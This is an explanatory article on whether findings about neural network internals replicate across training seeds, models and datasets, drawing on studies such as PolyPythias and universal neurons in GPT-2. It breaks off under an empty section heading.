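# How well statistical findings about neural network internals replicate across runs, models and datasets

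## Coarse and fine claims about a network's internals, and what it means to replicate one

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each computed from a batch of examples, until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Engineers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, but not what any single weight ends up doing. Interpretability researchers try to find this out after training, by recording and altering the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input.

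Most research on neural network internals covers only one or a few trained networks. Repeating the training from different random initial weights produces a different network, usually about as accurate as the first, but a finding about one network's internals may not hold for the other. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats this as a sampling problem. Researchers study some "model instances", each defined by an architecture, initial parameters and a training dataset, and want to draw conclusions about instances they haven't sampled. Whether those conclusions hold depends partly on how fine-grained the finding is.

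### One token through a small transformer

Current language models use the transformer architecture. Suppose a small transformer with six layers receives the text "the cat sat", split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. A lookup table turns the token "sat" into a list of 512 numbers. This list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that the transformer carries for each token from layer to layer. Each of the 512 positions is called a channel.

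Every layer adds to this vector twice. The first addition comes from the attention heads, of which our small model has eight per layer. Each head assigns a weight to "sat" and to each earlier token, takes a weighted average of information from their vectors, and adds the result to the vector of "sat". A head that puts nearly all its weight on the preceding token copies information about "cat" into the vector of "sat". The second addition comes from a block of 2,048 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 512 channels and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The block then adds a weighted combination of the 2,048 results to the vector. These results are called activations, as is any other number the network computes for a given input, including the channels of the residual stream.

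Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where h is the residual stream, Attn the heads together and MLP the block of neurons. They leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. Since every block only adds, the vector after six layers equals the entry in the lookup table plus twelve contributions.

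A coarse statistic is a number, or a curve over layers or training steps, that summarises many activations or weights at once. A researcher might run 10,000 tokens through the small model and find that the residual-stream vectors after layer 3 have an average cosine similarity of 0.4 (two vectors score 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular). A fine-grained claim concerns an identified part, such as a neuron, a direction, a head, or a circuit, which is a subset of components said to carry out a given behaviour. She might also report that neuron 1,207 in the same layer is active on names of weekdays and almost nowhere else. She can check the average in a second run by repeating the calculation, but she has to decide which neuron to look at before she can check the claim about neuron 1,207.

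### What can differ between two measurements

Suppose two laboratories report different averages for layer 3. Their networks may have started from different initial weights or seen the training examples in a different order, both of which usually depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's pseudo-random number generator. The hardware may have rounded differently. The networks may differ in architecture, training corpus or optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). The laboratories may have used different evaluation text. The analysts may also have made different choices, such as whether to drop the first token, where to set a threshold, or which seed to use if the analysis itself trains an auxiliary network.

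Fixing the training code, the data and the seed removes most of this list. The hardware remains, as do the evaluation text and analysts' choices unless the laboratories share those too. Hardware matters because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), repeated training on an ordinary processor with all randomness removed gave identical predictions, while on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different GPUs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training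 by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that five GPU models produced the same random integers from one seed up to an array size of 40,960, but the oldest GPU deviated at 40,961.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how much each source of nondeterminism contributes by varying one at a time and holding the rest constant. They trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times per condition on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy was about 90% in every condition.

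| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Test images that two runs classified differently |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU library only | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

If the first four sources acted independently, their variances would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.47. The measured value is 0.26, barely more than any source gives alone. This is because training amplifies any difference, however small, to roughly the same size. In the experiment in the bottom row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows and got nearly the full spread. The same one-bit change altered no predictions in a linear model, which has no hidden layer.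 Different sources also produced similar amounts of variation in a small recurrent language model. Inside the image classifier, similarity scores between the layers of different runs hardly depended on the source of variation.

This result changes how one should read an earlier experiment. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed initial weights and batch order and concluded that GPU randomness dominates the variation, because the ratio of standard deviations for test loss was above 80%. But every source looks dominant when tested by itself. In the table above, the GPU library alone reaches 85% of the combined spread, and initial weights alone reach 88%.

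In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all training noise and perturbed one of two identical copies of a network at a chosen moment. They measured the loss barrier, which is the rise in error along a straight line between the two final sets of weights. Altering one weight at the start reliably produced a barrier. The same perturbations had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen had found no such sensitive opening phase. In their experiments, accuracy varied almost as much when they switched the randomness on after 50 of 500 epochs (passes through the data) as when it was on from the start. The findings are compatible because Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end, and because a loss barrier and the spread of accuracy measure different things.

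*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a smaller experiment on a transformer language model with 300 million parameters, using five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both varied. Estimates from five runs have an error of about a third, so their ranking is not meaningful, but the figures again do not add up as independent contributions would.

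The size of the spread across seeds depends heavily on the measure. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range from 89.01% to 90.83%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, 50 seeds gave a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but this is an underestimate because all the runs shared pretrained weights. Part of the spread also comes from the choice of test images. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that seeds that do unusually well on one test set are only average on another. Accuracy varies unusually little compared with other measures, however. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small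 changes cannot alter the output. Over ten seeds, that share had a standard deviation of 28.8% and a gap of 83% between best and worst.

Networks that are equally accurate on familiar kinds of input can still differ on unfamiliar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), initial weights and data order affected accuracy only on unfamiliar inputs, where their effects were about equal. The two can also interact. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pairs the initial weights of ten seeds with the data orders of all ten and measures how well each network generalises after further training. A seed's original score did not predict how well its initial weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12) or how well its data order did with other initial weights (r = 0.02). Each pairing was run only once, so the evidence for an interaction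 is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to call an initialisation or a data order good without specifying the other.

### Levels of replication

The weakest form of replication recomputes a result from the same weights and the same text. It catches programming errors and unreported choices, but small numerical differences can remain. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), language models that always picked the most probable next token still gave varying outputs across twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Using 32-bit arithmetic brought the variance close to zero. The cause is again the order of addition, which depends on the shape of the batch, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. A last-digit difference matters when two candidate tokens are nearly tied, because it can change which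 one is picked, and then everything generated afterwards differs. An average over activations on a fixed text doesn't change abruptly in this way, so a large discrepancy there suggests that the cause is in the analysis.

Repeating the analysis on the same weights with different text tests whether the finding is a property of the network or only of the original text sample. For example, the weekday neuron may have been identified using only diaries, and might turn out to respond to any capitalised word in a broader corpus. If the finding does hold on new text, it has still been shown for only one network.

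The first step beyond a single network is to test a finding on another trained with a new seed but the same architecture and corpus. Trott regards this as the minimal test, because a finding that does not hold across models differing only in seed has little hope of generalising further. Such runs are expensive, but some are public, including 160-million-parameter Pythia language models that vary only the initial weights or only the data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses these models to separate the effects of the two. Changing the architecture or corpus is a harder test, and success supports a claim about a class of networks.

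The top level of replication uses new analysts who write their own code and make their own choices. Strictly speaking, this is a separate dimension, since independent analysts can work on old weights or new ones, and on old weights they test only the analysis. Replication by new analysts can fail in unexpected places. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which examines research by automated agents, describes one task in which a replication found a circuit that overlapped with the original, but the score used to evaluate the circuit moved from 0.66 to 0.72. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, and the paper treats it as a sign of a problem in the original evaluation procedure.

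### Why "the same neuron" has no fixed meaning across runs

From the new-seed level upwards, a fine-grained claim runs into a difficulty that has nothing to do with noise. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

neuron 2 = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

output = 4 × neuron 1 − 5 × neuron 2

For the input (1, 1), the activations are 3 and 2, and the output is 12 − 10 = 2. If we swap the two neurons and each keeps its output weight, neuron 1 becomes max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) with output weight −5, and neuron 2 becomes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂) with output weight 4. The same input now gives activations 2 and 3, and the output is −10 + 12 = 2. The layer adds the same two terms in the other order, so the output is unchanged for every input. After the swap, it is no longer true that neuron 1 is the more active one for (1, 1), but the average activation is still 2.5.

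*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the general rule for reordering a layer's neurons without changing the network's output. The columns of the weight matrix before the neurons, the neurons' offsets, and the rows of the matrix after them are all reordered in the same way. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,048! equivalent orderings, a number with almost 5,900 digits, and the random initial weights determine which one a run ends up with. Attention heads within a layer are also interchangeable, because the layer sums their outputs.

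The residual stream can be rotated as well as reordered without changing what the network computes. Suppose the stream has two channels and holds the vector (3, 4), and a neuron takes the weighted sum with weights (2, 1), which is 10. Rotate the vector and the weights by the same angle, so that the vector becomes (5, 0) and the weights become (2, −1). The weighted sum is still 10, although the second channel has gone from 4 to 0. The whole network also computes exactly what it did before if we rotate the vectors of all tokens at all layers in this way and adjust every weight matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it.

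Rotating a network's internal vectors preserves its output only under certain conditions. Neurons inside the block cannot be rotated, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately; Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis. In the stream, the obstacle is normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation does not change, but then usually multiplies each channel by a learned gain. Li and Shen therefore fold these gains into the next weight matrix before rotating, which does not change the output. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean over channels, and they convert it to RMSNorm by removing that mean from everything the blocks add to the stream. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) works out which changes are still allowed if the gains stay in place and all differ. The channels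 can be reordered and, under RMSNorm, the sign of any channel can be flipped. When he made only allowed changes to seven models, the outputs before the final softmax moved by at most 0.00013. Flipping signs in GPT-2, which is not allowed because the model uses LayerNorm, moved them by 105.8.

These results show that one function can have many internal labellings, but not that two separately trained networks are relabelled copies of each other. The evidence on that is mixed. Li and Shen searched for the reorderings and rotations that best aligned independently trained language models, and at 160 million parameters the barrier between the aligned pair almost vanished. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream, but this is still a hypothesis. Kwok and colleagues, however, could not reduce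 the barriers between their diverged image classifiers at all by reordering neurons, and they infer that the classifiers differ in function. Sweeney likewise found that channel-by-channel maps between models from distinct pretraining runs failed on held-out data, with only 0.5% to 3.1% of channels corresponding stably. Li and Shen allowed rotations and tuned them directly to lower the barrier, which is an easier target than pairing individual channels.

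To survive relabelling, a claim therefore has to identify a part of the network by something other than its index. Trott lists five criteria: what the part does, when in training it forms, how deep in the network it sits, how it interacts with other parts, and what region of weight space it occupies. A second run can confirm or refute the claim that some head in the middle layers attends to the previous token, but it can hardly test the claim that head 5 of layer 3 does so.

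### Scoring agreement

When a finding is a single number, replication is usually measured by how much that number varies across runs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final score across runs, with each run's score averaged over its last few checkpoints (saved states of the network) to remove step-to-step jitter. Whether the variation is large depends on the size of the difference being claimed. If the average cosine similarity varies by 0.02 between runs and by 0.3 between layers, the ranking of layers should hold across runs.

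Researchers often report the correlation between two curves, but a high correlation is easy to get. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 correlate at 0.98, although the first is a straight line and the second bends upwards to six times the height. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated, so a curve's height and the position of its turning points need separate checks.

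The score for identified parts comes from matching them across networks. The analyst runs the same text through both networks, computes the similarity between every part of one and every part of the other, pairs the parts to maximize total similarity, and calculates the share of pairs above a threshold. With more than two runs, Barez and colleagues average the score over all pairs of runs. A low score may result from the matching method. Sweeney relabelled the channels of large models with a known mixture of reorderings and sign flips, and found that matching on the signed correlation recovered just under half of the channels, while matching on its absolute value recovered all of them from the same activations.

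A high score can also mislead, so matching needs a chance baseline, the score that the same procedure gives on random or unrelated representations. If a random direction is compared with 10,000 other random directions, the best cosine similarity will be around 0.17 in 512 dimensions but around 0.8 in 16 dimensions. With a threshold of 0.7, practically every random direction in 16 dimensions would count as replicated. The baseline depends on the number of dimensions, the number of candidates and the threshold, so it has to be recomputed for each study. Barez and colleagues list missing comparisons with random activations among the field's common faults.

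A baseline of random vectors does not account for all the similarity that arises without training. Two untrained transformers with unrelated random weights receive the same tokens in the same order, and the residual stream carries each token's vector forward, so inputs that start out similar tend to remain similar several layers later. Similarity scores between these two networks can therefore be well above chance, although neither has learned anything. Running the full measurement on untrained networks of the same architecture shows how much agreement comes from the architecture and the text. If two untrained networks score 0.60 and two trained ones score 0.65, the trained networks' agreement is real, but hardly any of it is evidence that training leads to the same result twice.

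## Ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes

Because repeated training is expensive, most studies that compare language models across seeds rely on a few public collections. The Pythia suite, from the research group EleutherAI, has ten sizes between 14 million (14M) and 12 billion parameters, and it originally had one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, nine at each of the five smallest sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), which brought each of those sizes to ten. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Each step uses about two million tokens of the Pile, a collection of English documents.

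Earlier collections covered fewer sizes or fewer stages of training.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 runs (2021) | GPT-2, 124M and 355M | 10 | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs (2022) | BERT-base | 25 | final weights, plus 28 earlier checkpoints for 5 runs |
| Llama-2 runs (2024) | Llama-2, 7B | 10 | 21 per run, not public |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Pythia, 14M to 410M | 50 | 154 per run |

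BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, so results from the MultiBERTs may not hold for models that predict the next token. One of the larger GPT-2 runs, seed 21, has a known fault, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excludes that seed at both sizes.

### What the seed changes

In the PolyPythias, the seed determines both the initial weights and the contents of the batches. The training program shuffles the documents and then packs them end to end into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed changes the sequences as well as their order. Everything else stays the same. Because the initial weights and the batches change together, a difference between two of the ten runs could come from either.

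Six further runs at 160M were meant to separate the effects of initial weights and data order, with three labelled as varying "only data" and three "only parameters". Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the published weights and found that the labels are partly wrong. The "only parameters" models have their own random weights at step 0, but by step 1 they have exactly the initial weights of the original Pythia-160M. Tang and colleagues confirmed that the final models were trained from those weights by checking rows of the embedding table that belong to no token. Training only shrinks such rows, and in the final models they still point in the same direction as at step 1, with a cosine similarity above 0.999999997. These three runs also use the original data order, so they vary neither factor. The "only data" runs keep the original initial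 weights and change the data order, but not to the documented orders.

Contrary to its documentation, the release therefore contains no run in which only the initial weights differ. This casts doubt on attempts to separate the two effects using the released models, such as the one in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*.

The mislabelled runs accidentally show how much a small difference in the optimiser's state can matter. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and in these runs the averages still contained one gradient computed from the discarded weights. This was enough to make the weights of the three models, by the end of training, about as far from the original as those of the models with a different data order. Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers behaved in the same way after a one-bit change.

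Tang and colleagues then trained models that actually combine new initial weights with the original data order. To measure how closely related two models were, they used subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a preference, say for an animal, from number sequences written by a "teacher" model that has it. When teacher and student shared initial weights but not data order, 47% of the students ended with a stronger preference than every control student, compared with 16% when they shared only the data order and 19% when they shared neither. Initial weights therefore affect this measure while data order apparently doesn't, although the two contribute about equally to the spread in accuracy. The pattern did not recur in OLMo, another model family, where 37% of students exceeded the controls when they shared only initial weights with the teacher and 48% did when they shared only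 the corpus.

### Accuracy and probe scores

van der Wal and colleagues tested the 50 runs on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Within each size, accuracy followed much the same curve in every run, apart from two runs at 410M. Most of the improvement came after step 1,000, and larger models scored higher. At every size except 410M, accuracy fell somewhat between steps 10,000 and 100,000. On four of the eight benchmarks no model did better than guessing, so the agreement between runs there is uninformative.

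They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a token from the network's vectors. The seven tasks included tagging parts of speech, recognising names and judging sentiment. Each probe's input was a weighted average of the token's vectors over all layers, and the weights were learned together with the classifier. They used three measures to describe the results.

The first is macro-F1. Suppose a text contains 16 verbs and the probe labels ten words as verbs, eight of them correctly. Its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/16. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all classes, giving rare classes the same weight as common ones.

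A probe can learn to assign correct labels even to random vectors, so F1 alone may overstate what a network represents. Codelength accounts for both the probe's errors and its complexity. It is the amount of information needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The codelength ratio divides this amount by the codelength for the untrained model, so values near 0 mean that training has made the property much easier to read from the vectors.

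The third measure, the subspace angle, compares the probes from two successive checkpoints of one run. It is 0° if the probes use the same directions and 90° if their directions are perpendicular. The angle rises early in training and later falls to about 20°.

For each measure, van der Wal and colleagues joined the values for all tasks and checkpoints into one trajectory per size and correlated the trajectories between sizes. The average correlation was 0.99 for macro-F1, 0.98 for the codelength ratio and 0.94 for the subspace angle.

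These figures compare sizes. The evidence for consistency across seeds is the narrow spread around the average curves. Curves that all rise during training also tend to correlate highly, and pooling the tasks tends to raise the correlation further, because a task that is easy for one size tends to be easy for all. The subspace angle roughly follows the learning rate (the size of the weight changes), which peaks at about step 2,000 at every size, so part of the 0.94 may reflect this shared schedule. Because the angle is measured within a run, it can't show whether two runs encode parts of speech along corresponding directions.

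### Equal accuracy, different answers

Agreement between runs on individual questions was much weaker. van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. They compared each new run with the original run of the same size. Kappa settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there.

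Two models can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. They may share all 60 correct answers, or as few as 20 if the second model gets right all 40 questions that the first gets wrong. If their successes were unrelated, they would share 36 on average. If the models choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 0.25, and a kappa of 0.5 corresponds to an observed agreement of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The two models would then give different answers to 37 or 38 of the 100 questions and share between 41 and 60 correct answers.

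Kappa was higher early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs had learned little by then and all defaulted to the same wrong answers.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-token probabilities of five runs per size on 4,662 tokens. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two models' probabilities, p and q, are the same for every token. Up to about step 16, all runs spread their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. From then until step 256 they became more alike, because each was learning how common every token is regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart as they began to use context in different ways, though their loss kept falling. After that, runs of the larger models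 slowly grew more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than before training.

The later part of this pattern, divergence followed by slow reconvergence, also appeared in the MultiBERTs. The earlier part can't be tested there because the MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000. One caution is that the fastest changes in Pythia occur while the learning rate is still being raised.

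### Training maps and the two outlier runs

The two exceptions at 410M are seeds 3 and 4. Each scored more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten runs on at least one benchmark, and their training loss showed spikes. Van der Wal and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to examine how the weights of these runs developed.

For every checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights and biases, such as their average size, their variance and the largest singular value of the weight matrices (the most that a matrix can stretch a vector). They then fitted a hidden Markov model with five states to these statistics. Such a model assumes that each checkpoint belongs to one of a few unobserved states, each with its typical statistics and its own probabilities of moving to the others. If the weights are typically small in state 0 and large in state 1, and states tend to persist,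 then the sequence small, small, large, large suggests the states 0, 0, 1, 1. A run's sequence of states is called its training map.

In stable runs, the map was a straight line from state 0 to state 4. The table gives the average step at which each transition occurred, in thousands, with the spread across seeds. The 410M row omits the two outliers.

| Size | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
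| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

The timing repeats closely up to 160M. At 410M the first three transitions vary by more than 20,000 steps even among the stable runs, which van der Wal and colleagues leave unexplained. (Their prose puts two of the transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which does not match these values.)

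Seeds 3 and 4 entered state 2 too early and never made the transition to state 3, during which the size and variance of the weights normally fall. Instead, they jumped to state 4 as the singular values spread out, then fell back to state 0 as that spread collapsed. Benchmark accuracy dropped sharply at this point, long after the maps had departed from the normal course.

This suggests that a map might predict a run's final score. van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state and used linear regression to predict the final score from these counts. A 410M run that switched states at the average steps in the table would have the counts 28, 17, 38, 41 and 30. The regression explained 99% of the variance in final scores at 410M but only 3% at 160M. Maps built with the hidden Markov models of the 31M, 70M and 160M runs also explained over 90% of the variance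 at 410M, while the map built with that of the 14M runs explained 18%.

The 99% is less impressive than it seems, because five counts with a fixed total leave four free predictors, and with ten runs, four random predictors would explain about 44% of the variance on average. Most of the rest probably comes from the difference between the two failed runs, seeds 3 and 4, and the eight normal ones. The regression table lists −2.80 for seed 4, −0.57 for seed 3 and values between 0.29 and 0.49 for the other eight. Van der Wal and colleagues call these coefficients, but they sum to zero, as predicted scores would. If they are predicted scores, seed 4 alone accounts for about four fifths of the explained variance.

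The predictions were also unreliable with fewer than about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run on this basis would save at most 16% of the training. Van der Wal and colleagues don't explain this threshold, but a plausible reason is that stable runs reach their last state only around step 114,000, so earlier counts are incomplete. The learning rate also reaches its minimum near step 115,000, according to Tang and colleagues, after which the weights change more slowly.

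### Four small models compared by eye

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring structure at a larger scale than single parts of a network, but in more detail than an accuracy curve gives. They trained four copies of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, each with different initial weights and batch order. For each token in its context, they computed one susceptibility per head. It is negative if changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on that token even more, in which case the head presumably helps to predict the token.

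They then projected the cloud of points with UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to a few while trying to keep neighbouring points together. In all four runs the cloud was long and thin, and kinds of token such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases occupied similar regions. Blank spaces that follow other blank spaces formed a protruding "fin". This arrangement recurred even though the heads responsible for a given task differed from run to run. As the fin developed, its tokens first broke away from the main body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4.

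This comparison was largely visual. Wang and colleagues also plotted average susceptibilities over training, and the curves have similar shapes, but they calculated no similarity score between runs and studied only the first run in depth. UMAP distorts large distances and evens out differences in density. The elongated shape is weak evidence of shared learning, because in the first run a single direction already explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900, when the kinds of token had hardly separated. The later separation of these kinds into similar regions is stronger evidence, and a similarity score for it, with untrained models as a baseline, would be useful.

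### Abilities that divide runs into two groups

An average curve with a band around it describes a set of runs well if most of them lie near the average, but for some abilities they do not. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds per model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common outcome jumped from failure to success.

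They found the same division in a grammar task with 80 seeds per condition. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and one on word order. On test sentences that distinguish the rules, following the first gives 100% accuracy and following the second gives 0%. Three-layer models clustered around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had scored 100% and the rest 0%, their average would also have been 70%, although no run would have scored near it.

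Accuracy can exaggerate small differences because it counts each answer as either right or wrong, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the loss, which varies continuously. The runs still fell into two groups. Two groups also appeared when they reset the last attention layer and output layer of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 80 different seeds and continued training on a mixture containing 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of runs never learned to answer in the required format and scored near 0%, while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak and did not show this division.

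In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether each Pythia run could continue a repeated sequence of digits. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to. At 160M and 410M all ten did, but at different steps, and in each run the ability appeared abruptly, together with new attention patterns. While only some runs have the ability, an average over the ten seeds describes neither the runs that have it nor those that don't. The main test used a single prompt, but checks with several prompts showed the same pattern.

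Ten seeds are too few to rule out such divisions. If one run in ten belongs to a minority group, a set of ten runs has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none from that group. Because the sample is so small, two outliers among the ten 410M runs are also compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 56%.

The runs also share one corpus and one learning-rate schedule, and even a small change to the schedule may matter. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from its original seed with a newer version of the software, which lowers the learning rate more slowly. The learning rate summed over training was only about 6% higher, but the model's capacity for subliminal learning grew much less than in the other runs. In another copy, trained with the old software on different hardware, this capacity grew as it had in the original.

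Whether these results apply beyond 410M is also uncertain. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) includes three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, trained with and without a preliminary phase on artificial bracket sequences. Without that phase, the seeds' average benchmark scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the phase improved every seed's score by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

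## Individual neurons and clusters in repeated runs

Researchers began comparing single neurons across runs in image classifiers, a decade before the PolyPythias. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks that differ only in their initial weights learn the same features. They trained four networks with five convolutional layers on ImageNet, and all four reached almost the same accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). Then they ran the same images through two of them and correlated every unit in a layer of the first with every unit in the same layer of the second. (A unit in a convolutional layer is one filter, applied at every position in the image.)

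In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth. One possible reason is that the networks use different numbers of filters for the same concept. If one uses six filters for faces and the other five, one-to-one matching leaves a filter without a partner even though both networks cover faces equally well.

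To allow for this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. Sums of about five units worked fairly well in the first layer, and in the second layer two or three units did almost as well as all of them. They concluded that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the individual units that span them. The evidence is good only for the first layer. With no limit on the number of units, the prediction error was 0.17 in that layer, 0.37 in the second and 0.43 to 0.48 in the others. They limited the number by penalising large weights. Their two strongest penalties gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer, and from the third layer on, unrestricted sums did only slightly better.

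The same four networks also show that coarse findings can replicate when finer ones don't. Li and colleagues sorted the units in each layer by average activation, and the resulting curves were nearly the same for all four networks, except for the few most active units. But the most active units had different roles. In one network, the two most active first-layer units responded to plain black or light blue areas, while in two of the others none of the top eight did.

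### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models and added a chance baseline. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of the Pile for five GPT-2 runs at each of two sizes. The larger model has 98,304 neurons, so comparing two of its runs takes almost 10 billion correlations.

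For the baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations in the other run by a random matrix, which acts approximately as a rotation. Every resulting direction is a mixture of many neurons. If individual neurons had no special status, these mixtures would match as well as the real neurons do. A neuron's excess correlation is

excess = average over the other runs of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture).

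Suppose a neuron's best matches in the other four runs correlate with it at 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.85, and the best mixture of neurons in each run correlates with it at 0.25. Its excess correlation is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess is above 0.5, and they acknowledge that this threshold is arbitrary.

By this criterion, 4.16% of neurons were universal in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The reported figure for the larger GPT-2 is 1.23%, although the reported count of 1,253 neurons works out to 1.27%. A neuron tended to match about equally well in all the other runs. On average, its best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the most similar run than in the least similar one. The best match was also usually at a similar depth.

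The difference between the two GPT-2 sizes might mean that larger models have fewer universal neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as the small GPT-2 but less than a third of its universal share. The known fault in seed 21, the reference run for the larger GPT-2, may also have lowered that model's count.

### What the universal neurons do

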